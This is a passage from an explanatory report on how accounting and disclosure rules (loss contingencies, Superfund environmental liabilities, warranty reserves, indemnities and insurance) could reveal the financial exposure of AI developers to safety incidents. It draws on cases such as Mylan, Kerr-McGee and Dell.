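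### How Mylan's finance staff missed a $465 million problem

Mylan classified its EpiPen, an injector for severe allergic reactions, as a generic drug, which reduced the rebates it owed to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The SEC (2019) alleged that Mylan failed for about a year to tell investors what this might cost. The case shows more clearly than GM's when each duty begins, although it involved a legal problem rather than product safety.

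| Date | What happened | What the SEC said Mylan should have done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October to November 2014 | Medicaid officials told Mylan that the classification was wrong, and the Department of Justice demanded documents | Stop describing official disagreement as a mere possibility in its next annual report |
| October 2015 | Mylan gave the department an estimate of $12 million to $42 million in damages for a single quarter | Disclose a reasonably possible loss by its next quarterly report |
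| July 2016 | The department said it was ready to sue, and Mylan offered $50 million | Book a probable loss in the quarterly report it filed on August 9 |
| October 2016 | Mylan agreed to pay $465 million and disclosed the investigation for the first time | |

As a control, Mylan's finance and legal staff met every quarter to discuss significant contingencies, but no rule required anyone to bring the important information to the meeting. According to the complaint, some of the finance staff who assessed the EpiPen matter had not heard about material developments in the investigation, though others who helped prepare the accounts knew how it was progressing. Mylan had also disclosed similar investigations into its other drugs, which made its silence about its most profitable product harder to defend.

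Mylan paid $30 million to settle the case, according to the SEC's *Mylan to Pay $30 Million for Disclosure and Accounting Failures*. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb treated the case as a guide to when companies must disclose otherwise confidential investigations. An AI developer under investigation over its models must also work out when to disclose it, and cannot stay silent merely because the authorities have not yet sued.

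### Getting a safety team's findings to the accountants

An AI developer could easily repeat both mistakes. Suppose a safety researcher finds that a released model sometimes reveals one customer's confidential data to another. Engineers fix the fault within a day and record it as a technical issue. The finance staff never hear of it, and six months later the affected customers sue.

To prevent this, the developer could keep one log of safety incidents and serious flaws in released models, and let a few people in finance read it from the first day. The safety team should not have to decide first whether a flaw will cost money, as GM's engineers effectively did for its accountants. Before each quarter's accounts close, safety, legal and finance staff would review the log together. They would bring complaints, letters from regulators, damages estimates and any settlement offers, so that the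 review did not rely on what people happened to mention. A named safety manager would confirm in writing that the log was complete, and finance would record why it considered each loss probable, reasonably possible or remote.

One drawback is that plaintiffs can often obtain internal records, and researchers who expect a hostile lawyer to read the log may write less in it. Limiting access would reduce the risk of leaks but would not keep the log out of court. Routing everything through the lawyers instead would be a mistake, since one of GM's lawyers also knew about the switch for those 19 months.

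The people who draft the risk factors also need the log. A failed test of an unreleased model creates no loss to record, but it can make a warning that a safeguard "may" fail as misleading as Mylan's warning that officials might disagree with its classification. Those officials had already told Mylan that the classification was wrong, on a call that included several of its executives.

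## What environmental liability rules revealed and missed

US companies have been specifically required to tell investors about pollution since the 1970s. These rules are the longest test of whether financial filings can expose harm to outsiders, because people who live near a contaminated site often own no shares in the company and buy nothing from it. Many people AI might harm are in the same position. In both cases, a company that harms outsiders has nothing to record in its accounts unless somebody can make it pay.

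### How Superfund put a price on old pollution

Before 1980, a company that had legally buried chemical waste decades earlier usually had no obvious liability for it. Then chemicals from an old dump seeped into homes at Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York, and hundreds of families had to leave. Congress responded in December 1980 with a law known as Superfund, which lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make four groups pay to clean up a contaminated site: the current owner or operator, whoever owned or ran the site when the waste arrived, companies that sent waste there, and transporters who chose the site. The government does not have to show that any of them was careless or broke the law at the time. If their waste has mixed, it can demand the whole cost from any one of them.

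Superfund also produces information in stages. The EPA lists the worst sites, names the companies it thinks are liable ("potentially responsible parties"), has engineers study the contamination, and publishes its chosen remedy with an estimated cost.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a site will cost $30 million to clean up, and that a company sent 20% of the waste. If all the other companies pay their shares, it owes:

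0.20 × $30 million = $6 million

If the companies that sent half of the waste have gone bankrupt, the rest must cover the whole bill, and the company owes:

(0.20 ÷ 0.50) × $30 million = $12 million

### What companies must report

ASC 410-30, the US accounting standard on clean-up obligations, requires the company to book the $12 million, because it must count its share of what the others will not pay. According to Deloitte's *Accounting for Environmental Obligations*, the standard builds on the general rule for possible losses but adds guidance that fits American environmental law. This guidance leaves managers less room to judge a loss unlikely. If someone has brought a clean-up claim, or probably will, and the company has a connection to the site, it must presume that it will lose and cannot wait for a verdict. *Environmental Disclosure* (2004), a report by Congress's investigative agency,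 the Government Accountability Office, notes that accountants treat an EPA letter naming a company as a responsible party as a sign that a loss is probable.

Before the SEC's staff issued Staff Accounting Bulletin 92 in 1993, some companies reported their liabilities minus the insurance money they hoped to receive. If the company in the example expected $4 million from its insurer, it might have reported a liability of $8 million. Under the bulletin it must report the full $12 million, and it can list the $4 million as an asset only if the insurer will probably pay. In the speech *Environmental Liability Disclosure Update*, SEC commissioner Roberts (1995) explained that the old practice hid the size of the liability and discouraged investors from asking whether the insurer would pay. According to Deloitte's *Disclosure Considerations*, the SEC's staff also typically require details that ASC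 410-30 only encourages.

Under Item 103 of Regulation S-K, which covers legal proceedings, companies cannot leave out environmental cases on the grounds that they are routine. According to the text on FindLaw, a company must describe an environmental case if it is material, if it involves more than 10% of current assets, or if a government is a party and could impose a penalty of $300,000 or more. The company may choose a higher penalty threshold, up to $1 million or 1% of its current assets, whichever is less. The SEC set the threshold at $100,000 in 1982 and raised it in 2020, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

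Even $1 million is only about 0.00025% of Alphabet's annual revenue, so the threshold makes large companies disclose cases that accountants would not consider material. No such threshold applies to cases about AI. SpaceX would have to describe a government case seeking a $2 million penalty over air pollution from the gas turbines that power xAI's data centers, but it could normally leave out a case seeking the same penalty over Grok's answers.

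The threshold also generally excludes clean-up costs that a company agrees to in ordinary Superfund negotiations with the EPA, because they are generally not penalties under an SEC staff interpretation reproduced in PwC's *Section 105 Item 103 Legal Proceedings* (2008). A company might therefore have to report a $300,000 fine but not a $20 million clean-up, unless the clean-up met one of the other two tests.

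International rules are broader in one respect. Under IAS 37, a company must also book an obligation it has created for itself, if its published policies or past conduct have led others to expect it to act. The standard gives the example of an oil company that contaminates land in a country with no clean-up law but has widely published a policy of cleaning up contamination it causes. Similarly, if MiniMax promised to compensate everyone harmed by a particular fault in a model it had already released, it might have to book the expected cost even if no court would enforce the promise. A promise about how it will develop future models would not count, because the obligation must come from something that has already happened.

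IAS 37 also requires companies to discount distant payments, which can greatly reduce the reported liability. A $100 million clean-up due in 30 years appears as about $55 million at a discount rate of 2%, but only $23 million at 5%. Readers therefore need to know the rate and the time horizon. *Time to clean up environmental liabilities reporting* (2021) examined European listed companies from 2005 to 2016 and found that in years when a company had material environmental liabilities, it disclosed both figures only 35% of the time. The US standard allows discounting only if the company can reliably determine the amount and timing of the payments.

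### How much companies left out

The best-known estimate comes from a study the EPA completed in 1998, in which a contractor compared the agency's enforcement records with companies' annual reports. Rose Foundation's *Request for Rulemaking for Clarification of Material Disclosures* (2002), a petition to the SEC from an environmental charity, reports the study's finding that 74% of companies failed to disclose cases that could have led to penalties above $100,000. Companies correctly disclosed 26% of proceedings with penalties, 16% of those in which a court ordered an environmental project, and 4% of those that required a clean-up under the main hazardous waste law.

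The EPA never published the study. According to GAO, EPA officials who checked the results found many cases where companies had disclosed information that the contractor had marked as missing. Some companies had reported a case before the period that the contractor searched, and some of the search terms were too narrow. The two lowest figures are also misleading because the SEC did not count the cost of clean-ups or environmental projects toward the $100,000. Many of the companies that omitted them may therefore have been following the rule.

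Missed disclosures are less likely to explain the low figure for penalties. Even if the contractor had missed as many disclosures as it found, companies would have disclosed only 52% of those proceedings. A later study by Andrea Romi, a researcher at the University of Arkansas, found that 72% of 309 companies with such cases between 1996 and 2005 did not follow the rule, according to the business publication CFO. Her result is somewhat reassuring because it is close to the EPA's, although any search of filings can miss the same oddly worded passages.

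Small claims can also add up to a large liability that no single disclosure reveals. In 1993 GAO read the annual reports of the 16 largest publicly held property insurers, which faced thousands of claims from polluters they had insured. Eight insurers said in their reports for 1991 that they were in potentially costly disputes over such claims, but only three gave a dollar figure. GAO thought one reason might be that no single claim reached 10% of an insurer's assets. However, Item 103 requires a company to add together cases that raise largely the same legal or factual issues. If dozens of small lawsuits alleged that one chatbot encouraged self-harm, its developer might therefore have to count them as one.

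In its 2004 review, GAO tried to measure how well companies complied with the SEC's environmental disclosure rules, but concluded that it couldn't. It found 27 studies, discarded 12 as badly flawed or irrelevant, and judged that the other 15 all had strong limitations. Nine had tried to assess compliance, but all of them used criteria that went beyond the rules or rested on the researchers' own reading of them. More fundamentally, only the companies had the records needed to determine what they should have disclosed. If a company disclosed little, outsiders could not tell whether it had no liabilities, had judged them immaterial or had broken the rules. Readers of an AI developer's filing have the same problem when it discloses little about safety risks.

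### What pushed companies to disclose

In *Factors Influencing Firms' Disclosures about Environmental Liabilities* (1997), Mary Barth, Maureen McNichols and Peter Wilson studied what influenced how much companies disclosed. They compared disclosures from 1989 to 1993 by 257 companies, in four industries with many Superfund sites, with information from the EPA and other public sources. Regulation and enforcement influenced how much a company disclosed, as did its concerns about lawsuits and negotiations, its dealings with investors, and uncertainty over how the responsible parties would divide the cleanup costs. Uncertainty about the sites themselves had no significant effect, although some companies give it as their reason for being vague.

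Clearer instructions also seem to have helped. A study by Elizabeth Stanny, one of those GAO reviewed, covered 199 large companies from 1991 to 1993 and found that more of them reported environmental liabilities after the SEC's staff issued Bulletin 92. Roberts also saw an improvement, but he complained that companies still relied on boilerplate and often failed to say how far their losses might exceed the amounts they had booked. He suspected that companies' voluntary environmental reports were better than their filings, and said the two should be consistent.

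GAO's review suggests that power companies are more likely to estimate the cost of emissions limits once those limits are law. Congress tightened limits on emissions from coal plants in 1990, and 22 of 38 utilities estimated in their filings for that year what this would cost them. In 2003, when Congress had set no limits on greenhouse gases, 19 of 20 large utilities mentioned possible limits in their filings, usually warning that the effect could be material, but none gave an estimate. The comparison is rough because the pollutants and years differ, but developers' warnings about future AI laws look much more like the 2003 filings.

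Public lists of contaminated sites put pressure on companies in a different way. Ronald Dye argued that companies can stay silent when investors are unsure whether they have anything to report. Once the EPA has publicly named a company as a responsible party, investors know that it has something to report, so it can no longer rely on their doubt. The EPA also sent SEC staff the names of responsible parties and of companies in environmental court cases, and the staff used them when reviewing filings, according to the SEC's *Current Issues and Rulemaking Projects Outline* (2000).

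The lists were sometimes hard to use because some of the EPA's data identified individual facilities, and SEC staff could not easily work out which parent company filed the reports. GAO found only four SEC enforcement actions over environmental disclosure since 1977, none of which began with the staff who review filings.

### Whether disclosure reduced the harm

A company can disclose its pollution accurately without reducing it. Studies of environmental disclosure long focused on what companies wrote, but newer research has measured what they did afterward. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar et al., 2021) examined a 2013 rule that required listed British companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to those of similar companies elsewhere in Europe.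 There is no such evidence for the SEC's climate rule, because the agency suspended it soon after adopting it in 2024 and has since proposed rescinding it, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026).

After the explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine, Congress required public companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Regulators already published these records online, so the requirement made no new information public. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) found that safety citations at these mines fell by 11%, injuries by 13%, and output per worker by about 0.9%, relative to mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. Including the records in financial reports apparently made managers pay more attention to them.

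Both studies concern harms that were already being counted in a standard way. A rule that made AI developers describe safety incidents in their own words might have a much weaker effect.

### How Kerr-McGee left its liabilities behind

A visible liability can also tempt a company to shed the liability without cleaning up the pollution. Kerr-McGee was an oil and gas company that had also mined uranium, treated wood with creosote and made an ingredient of rocket fuel, leaving contaminated sites across the country. According to the Department of Justice's *United States Announces $5.15 Billion Settlement of Litigation Against Subsidiaries of Anadarko*, Kerr-McGee's managers concluded that the clean-up costs were a burden on the oil and gas business. In 2002 and 2005 they moved that business into a new company, which took the Kerr-McGee name. The old company kept the environmental liabilities,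 became Tronox, and separated from the new company in March 2006. Less than three months later, the oil company Anadarko agreed to buy the new Kerr-McGee.

Tronox went bankrupt in 2009. The government and a trust for Tronox's creditors sued, and in December 2013 a bankruptcy judge ruled that Kerr-McGee had moved the assets to keep them from creditors. He found that the defendants owed as much as $14.5 billion, according to the news site Rappler. They settled the following April for $5.15 billion, of which about $4.4 billion was for clean-ups and other environmental claims, including about $985 million for some 50 abandoned uranium mines in and around the Navajo Nation. According to the EPA's *Settlement Documents*, the settlement took effect in January 2015, which was almost nine years after the separation.

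Tronox's prospectus described the contaminated sites, and the separation agreement showed that Kerr-McGee would reimburse no more than $100 million of the clean-up costs. It was harder to tell whether Tronox could pay the rest. Its shareholders later sued, alleging that it had booked far too little for clean-ups, and in 2010 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. Anadarko's accounts were not a much better guide to the eventual cost. In its annual report for 2013, published after the ruling, it had booked $850 million for the case, about a sixth of what it agreed to pay a few weeks later.

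In 1998 the Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for a subsidiary's Superfund costs. Pat Akey and Ian Appel found in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) that subsidiaries whose parents gained protection from the decision increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in pollution control.

Readers of AI filings should therefore check which legal entity would owe the money. SpaceX's accounts combine the parent with its subsidiaries, but a person injured by Grok might have a claim only against xAI, and a parent does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts. The injured person may be able to reach far fewer assets than the accounts show. A filing's exhibits list significant subsidiaries and include any major contract that divides liabilities between companies.

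### Which of these conditions exist for AI

Environmental disclosure worked best when a statute specified who had to pay, an outside register showed which companies had a problem, and past clean-ups showed roughly what a new one would cost.

The United States has no equivalent of Superfund for AI. An injured person must usually rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law, and courts are still deciding how these apply to chatbots. Responsibility may be divided between the developer, the company that built a product on the model and the person who used it. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further, treating software, including AI, as a product and making producers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. But the injured person must still show that the product was defective, and the directive covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damaged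 property and lost data. It also applies only to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, whereas Superfund covered waste that companies had buried decades before the law passed.

Readers cannot yet properly check a company's filings against outside registers of AI incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the reports are confidential, and the public summaries, due from 2027, will not identify the developers. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer project, does name companies, but it depends largely on press coverage, so it tends to miss incidents that journalists don't report. Evidence of AI incidents is also easier to lose than evidence of pollution. An inspector can test the soil under a factory 40 years after it was polluted, but the records of what a model did may exist only on its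 developer's servers, and the developer may delete them.

Cost histories vary with the kind of harm, as do the other two conditions.

| Harm | Who must pay | Outside record | Past costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying pirated books | Copyright law sets damages for each work | Copyright Office records and court files | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, about $3,000 per work |
| Death or self-harm after talking to a chatbot | Courts are still deciding | Complaints filed in court | Mostly confidential settlements |
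| A break-in by a developer's own model | Largely untested in court | Developers' own announcements and confidential reports to the state | Almost none |
| A catastrophic accident | Ordinary liability law, though the damage could exceed the developer's assets | None before the event | None |

Copyright liability comes closest to the conditions that Superfund created, although it has little to do with whether a model is safe. Readers would have good reason to be suspicious if a developer had copied a known number of registered books from a pirate library but its accounts mentioned no possible loss. They could conclude very little from accounts that didn't mention possible losses from break-ins.

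Even if all three conditions were met, a future catastrophe would not show up in the accounts. By 2010, a federal law made oil companies pay for spills, regulators recorded spills, and the companies had decades of experience with the costs. That April, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and began the largest marine oil spill in US history. The accident eventually cost BP about $65 billion. BP's 2009 accounts included no loss for it because it had not happened yet.

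## Reading warranties, indemnities and insurance

Most possible losses stay out of a company's accounts until something goes wrong, as the cost of Deepwater Horizon stayed out of BP's, but a company records the expected cost of a warranty as soon as it sells the product. A warranty is a promise to repair or replace a product if it fails within a certain time, and the liability recorded for it is called a warranty reserve. A company that sells thousands of similar machines can estimate fairly well how many will break down, even though it doesn't know which ones, so accountants treat the cost as probable from the day of the sale.

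The warranty reserve helps outsiders because it is based on managers' forecast of how often their products will fail, which can be checked against later payments. AI developers' accounts contain no comparable forecast for their models, mainly because of what they promise in their contracts. Insurance premiums could be a substitute, since they are an outsider's price for a similar risk, but insurers are wary of AI and companies rarely publish what they pay.

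### How the warranty table works

ASC 460, the US accounting standard on guarantees, requires a company to publish a table showing how its warranty reserve changed over the year. Suppose a manufacturer sells a million dishwashers a year and at first expects to spend $12 on each under warranty.

| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening balance | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| New warranties, on this year's sales | +12 | +12 | +15 |
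| Changes in estimates for earlier sales | 0 | +3 | +9 |
| Payments | −12 | −14 | −18 |
| Closing balance | 20 | 21 | 27 |

In year 2 the reserve grew by only 5%, which a reader might put down to rising wages for repair staff. The more important change is in the third line, where the company added $3 million for dishwashers it had already sold because it now expected them to cost more than it had thought. In year 3 that addition tripled, and the company also set aside $15 instead of $12 for each new machine, which suggests it had not fixed the fault. If it announced a recall in the middle of year 4, anyone who had read the accounts for year 2, published early in year 3, would have had more than a year's warning.

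The warranty table would not show which part was failing or whether anyone could get hurt. Companies usually publish one table for their whole product range, and a broken hinge can cost as much to repair as a motor that catches fire.

A jump in the warranty reserve doesn't always mean a defect. Warranty Week (2011), a newsletter about warranty costs, reported that White Electronic Designs added more than seven times its opening balance of $72,000 to its reserve. The company had sold its display division but kept the liability for products the division had already sold.

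Companies that follow international rules also publish a table, but IAS 37 lets them combine new warranties with increases for earlier sales. In year 3 the dishwasher company could report a single addition of $24 million, and readers could not tell how much of it was for machines sold in earlier years.

### What researchers learned from warranty reserves

The US requirement took effect at the end of 2002 and gave researchers data they had never had. In *Warranty Reserve* (2008), Cohen, Darrough and colleagues studied 600 companies that disclosed quarterly warranty figures between 2003 and 2006. *The Accounting Review* published the final version in 2011.

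On average, companies with higher warranty reserves went on to sell more and earn higher profits, and investors reacted more favorably to their quarterly results. This is probably because companies with reliable products can afford to offer more generous warranties. Unusually high warranty payments, however, tended to come before weaker results. Rising claims and rising estimates of warranty costs on past sales are therefore more worrying than a large reserve.

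Cohen and colleagues also found signs that some companies manipulated their warranty estimates. Warranty expense averaged about 1% of sales but about 11% of operating income, so a company that lowered its estimate by a tenth could raise its operating income by roughly 1%. Companies that narrowly avoided a loss or a fall in earnings reported significantly lower warranty expenses than other companies. Some of them may have had fewer breakdowns, but there is no obvious reason why breakdowns would be rarest at companies that barely met their targets. Investors seem to have been suspicious too, because they valued these companies as though their warranty liabilities were larger than reported.

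Investors could see signs of a defect in Dell's accounts only after the company had shipped the affected computers. According to court papers made public in 2010, Dell shipped at least 11.8 million computers between May 2003 and July 2005 that were at risk of failing because of faulty capacitors, small components that store electric charge. It booked about $300 million for repairs and replacements in late 2005.

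Cohen and colleagues recount that in December 2006 an analyst accused Dell of still setting aside too little for warranty costs. In 2007 Dell announced that an internal investigation had found staff adjusting various accounts to meet quarterly targets, sometimes with senior executives' knowledge. It restated more than four years of results. Even honest accountants need engineers to tell them about a fault, and at General Motors that took 19 months for the ignition switch.

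### What AI developers promise their customers

AI developers promise their customers much less than dishwasher makers do. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, business contracts typically give no warranty of the model's performance and cap the developer's liability at 12 months of fees.

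| Contract term | What the customer typically gets | Where the cost appears in the developer's accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warranty of performance or safety | Nothing, because the developer supplies the model "as is" | Nowhere |
| Service credits | A partial refund if the service is unavailable for too long | As lower revenue |
| Copyright indemnity | Payment of legal costs and damages, with exceptions | In the notes, and as a liability once a loss is probable |
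| Liability cap | At most a year's fees for most other losses | Nowhere, though it keeps potential losses small |

Suppose a hospital group pays a developer $2 million a year, and bad advice from the model costs the group $50 million. If the contract caps liability at 12 months' fees, the group could recover at most $2 million, or 4% of its loss. OpenAI's 2025 terms for individual consumers capped liability at the past year's fees or $100, whichever was greater.

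Caps and disclaimers bind only people who agreed to the contract. If the bad advice injured a patient who had never dealt with the developer, the patient could sue for the full damages. The developer would then have to apply the ordinary rules on possible losses. Courts may also refuse to enforce a cap, for instance when the company was grossly negligent.

Service credits are the closest thing to a warranty in many of these contracts, but they cover only availability. Microsoft has promised that its Azure OpenAI service will be available 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If the service falls short, customers get back 10% of that month's fee, or 25% if availability drops below 99%. They would get no credit for dangerous answers from a model that stayed available all month.

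Developers offer customers the most protection on copyright. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all agree to defend business customers who are sued over intellectual property. These promises have exceptions. OpenAI's, for example, have excluded customers who should have known that an output infringed someone's rights, who altered the output, or who switched off the relevant filters. The last exception gives customers a financial reason to leave those filters on, although they mainly prevent copying.

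According to CSIS, these indemnities do not cover wrongful death, injury, defamation, discrimination, AI-driven cyberattacks or harm from a model's autonomous actions. For most of these, the 12-month cap still limits what the customer can recover. CSIS acknowledges the reasonable defense that developers cannot yet price their own exposure, so they can hardly take on their customers' too. But it adds that even the largest customers accept these terms, because only a handful of companies sell the most capable models.

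A developer that promises nothing about safety has no warranty costs to book, however often its models misbehave. If Claude or Grok began giving harmful answers twice as often, its developer might spend more on engineers to fix the problem, but it would report their wages as part of research expense. No separate line would show that managers had become more pessimistic about a model they had already released. If only one developer offered a safety warranty, it would look worse on paper than its rivals because it alone would have a warranty liability to report.

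### How indemnities appear in the accounts

Under ASC 460, a company must disclose a material indemnity. It must also disclose the most it could have to pay, unless it cannot estimate that amount. Most companies write that they cannot. In a note to its 2025 accounts, reproduced by edgar.tools, Alphabet wrote that it could not reasonably estimate the maximum for its indemnities, which cover customers of its cloud business among others. In the same note, it put a maximum of $5.7 billion on its guarantees of other companies' purchases of power equipment. The difference is understandable, because the cost of a future lawsuit is harder to estimate than the price of an equipment order.

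Alphabet also wrote that at the end of 2025 it had no material indemnity claims that were probable or reasonably possible. If a later note omits this statement, Alphabet has probably received a claim large enough to matter to a company of its size.

*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses indemnities with no upper limit. If they cover copyright claims, as its standard business terms do, Anthropic would have to pay for the defense even if a rightsholder sued hundreds of its customers. The contracts among the exhibits may show whether Anthropic has promised any large customer more than its standard terms, although companies may black out terms that are immaterial and that they treat as confidential.

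### What an insurance premium could reveal

An insurer that agrees to pay for someone else's accidents has to decide how likely they are. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a developer pays $5 million a year for $50 million of cover, and the insurer expects to spend 60% of premiums on claims. If every accident used up the whole policy, the insurer would be assuming an annual probability of:

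(0.60 × $5 million) ÷ $50 million = 6%

The insurer would lose money if it underestimated the risk and lose customers if it overestimated it, so it has a better reason to be accurate than a developer writing a blog post. But the estimate covers only the first $50 million of damage. The insurer would pay the same for a $100 million accident as for a $100 billion one, so the premium contains almost no information about how bad the worst case could be.

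Insurers also act on what they learn. LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI, explains that policyholders can lower their premiums by reducing their risks, and that an insurer benefits from any further reduction after selling the policy. Car insurers, for example, pay for safety research and monitor how some customers drive. Highly volatile losses are a problem for insurers because they require insurers to hold more capital in reserve.

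### Why insurers are excluding AI

For now, many insurers are preparing to avoid the risk. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in 2025, and the one for general liability policies took effect on January 1, 2026. By September it was on thousands of policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). CSIS cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude damage related to AI.

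Some of the wording is very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company might lose cover for a claim just because the plaintiff alleged that the company used AI. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

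An insurer with an approved exclusion does not have to use it. AIG, for instance, obtained approval for one but said it had no current plans to use it. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September, which leaves insurers and policyholders to argue about cover after a loss.

Erin Kenneally is more pessimistic in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*. She says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it, but her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

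CSIS also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, that shows whether eight kinds of corporate insurance cover 14 AI risks. Cover is available in 13 of the 112 combinations, limited in nine and excluded in the other 90. These totals make the gap in cover look larger than it is, because no company expects every kind of policy to cover every risk. For example, ordinary liability policies still covered injuries caused by defective AI, so it mattered less that cyber insurance did not.

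Insurers may exclude AI risks because they don't know what to charge, so the exclusions don't necessarily mean the industry has judged AI to be dangerous. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, the organizers acknowledged that most answers rested on opinion rather than data, since insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI at all. Past losses are little help in setting prices because they vary so widely. CSIS contrasts the C$812 that Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot misinformed a passenger with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

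A second difficulty is that many customers use the same few models. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses." An insurer can cover 10,000 houses against fire because they rarely burn at the same time, but a flaw in one widely used model could affect all its customers at once.

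AI losses may also be harder to undo than cyber losses. In one case discussed in Actuarial Review, a magazine for insurance mathematicians, ChatGPT produced a false claim that a Norwegian man had murdered his children. An expert quoted in the magazine said OpenAI could block the claim from appearing but could not erase it.

### The cover that developers can buy

Some insurers do offer AI cover. In June 2026 CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products, and Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool after evaluating the tool itself. These policies come closest to the outside check that readers would want, but according to CSIS, such specialist cover reaches at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

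The largest developers can buy more cover, though not much more relative to their size. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, but another person familiar with the policy told the newspaper the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would have paid only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover that settlement.

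Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident might cause more harm than any single insurer, or possibly even the insurance industry "in the aggregate," has the capacity to cover. Capacity means the capital that insurers are willing to put at risk. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the company doubted whether insurers had the expertise.

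The warning would be just as true of OpenAI. It describes how large a loss could be but doesn't indicate how likely Anthropic thinks one is. Insurers have also declined to cover all the damage from nuclear accidents and terrorism, so the warning could apply either to an unusually dangerous product or to one whose accidents are rare but could be enormous.

A lack of insurance also doesn't show that a developer is careless. Mowshowitz calculated in October that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, not counting the proceeds of its public offering. A company with that much cash could pay a $300 million claim with less than 0.25% of it, and might reasonably choose not to buy insurance.

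### What a filing must reveal about insurance

No general US rule requires a company to list its insurance policies, their limits or their premiums, but a company must discuss a lack of insurance in its risk factors if this makes its shares materially riskier. When FASB wrote the rule on possible losses in 1975, it decided not to require companies to disclose uninsured risks. Companies usually report premiums as part of general overheads, along with office rent and lawyers' fees.

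The clearest requirement is that a prospectus explain how the company insures or indemnifies its directors and officers against lawsuits. Sellers notes that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for this insurance. These premiums mostly reflect the chance that shareholders will sue, which rises when any company goes public, so they are a poor measure of model safety.

Readers can learn more about a company's insurance after a loss, when the accounts may show an expected insurance payment as an asset and the notes may mention that an insurer disputes a claim. They can also compare the company's warnings about insurance from year to year. If Anthropic went from saying that it "may" be unable to obtain adequate cover to saying that it had been unable to, that would be significant evidence of how insurers saw the company, even if no price was disclosed.

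A developer can also insure itself through a captive, an insurance company that it owns. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored this. The developer's accounts combine the two companies, so the premium it pays the captive cancels out. Even if the developer published the premium, it would reflect an outsider's view of the risk only if the captive had passed much of that risk to other insurers.

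### Whether new promises would give readers something to check

One proposal is for developers to give explicit safety warranties, which would create a reserve that outsiders could examine. A developer could promise to pay customers a fixed sum whenever its model revealed their confidential data to someone else, or to refund fees if an independent test found that its filters blocked fewer dangerous requests than advertised. It would then have to estimate how often it would pay, and any increase in that estimate for models already on sale would appear in the third line of the table.

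A safety warranty would have a precedent in cybersecurity, where CrowdStrike has offered some customers a warranty of up to $1 million if hackers get past its service. Competition can spread such promises quickly. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced copyright indemnities for users of their AI products between September and December 2023. If one developer offered a safety warranty, customers could ask the others why they did not.

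Warranty reserves would be hard to interpret because the developer would choose what to promise. It would probably warrant what it already does well, define failures narrowly and exclude the rest, so a small reserve might mean either a safe model or a limited warranty. The figures would also cover only losses to customers who noticed a failure and made a claim. They could work well for assessing the risk of confidential data leaks, which are fairly frequent and have a cost that can be estimated. They would be useless for assessing the risk of a catastrophe, because a developer could promise any sum and still book no reserve if it considered the event improbable.

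If insurance were compulsory, insurers would estimate the risk instead of leaving it to the developer. CSIS describes a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, that governments require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as they do for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear plant must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Bengio hopes that insurers would investigate developers before covering them, and that developers would invest in safety to satisfy the insurers.

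CSIS takes the idea seriously but considers the nuclear comparison limited. There are only about a hundred reactors, in known places and under one regulator, whereas AI models run in thousands of companies at once.

A further objection is that rare catastrophes leave no claims history. Suppose that five developers each operate for five years without one. That makes 25 developer-years, and a common statistical rule of thumb puts the highest annual probability consistent with this record, at 95% confidence, at about:

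3 ÷ 25 = 12%

Insurers would need around 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe to rule out an annual risk above 1 in 1,000 per developer. Even that calculation assumes the risk stays the same, although developers replace their models every few months. Two competent insurers could therefore quote prices that differ by a factor of ten or more, and neither could prove the other wrong.

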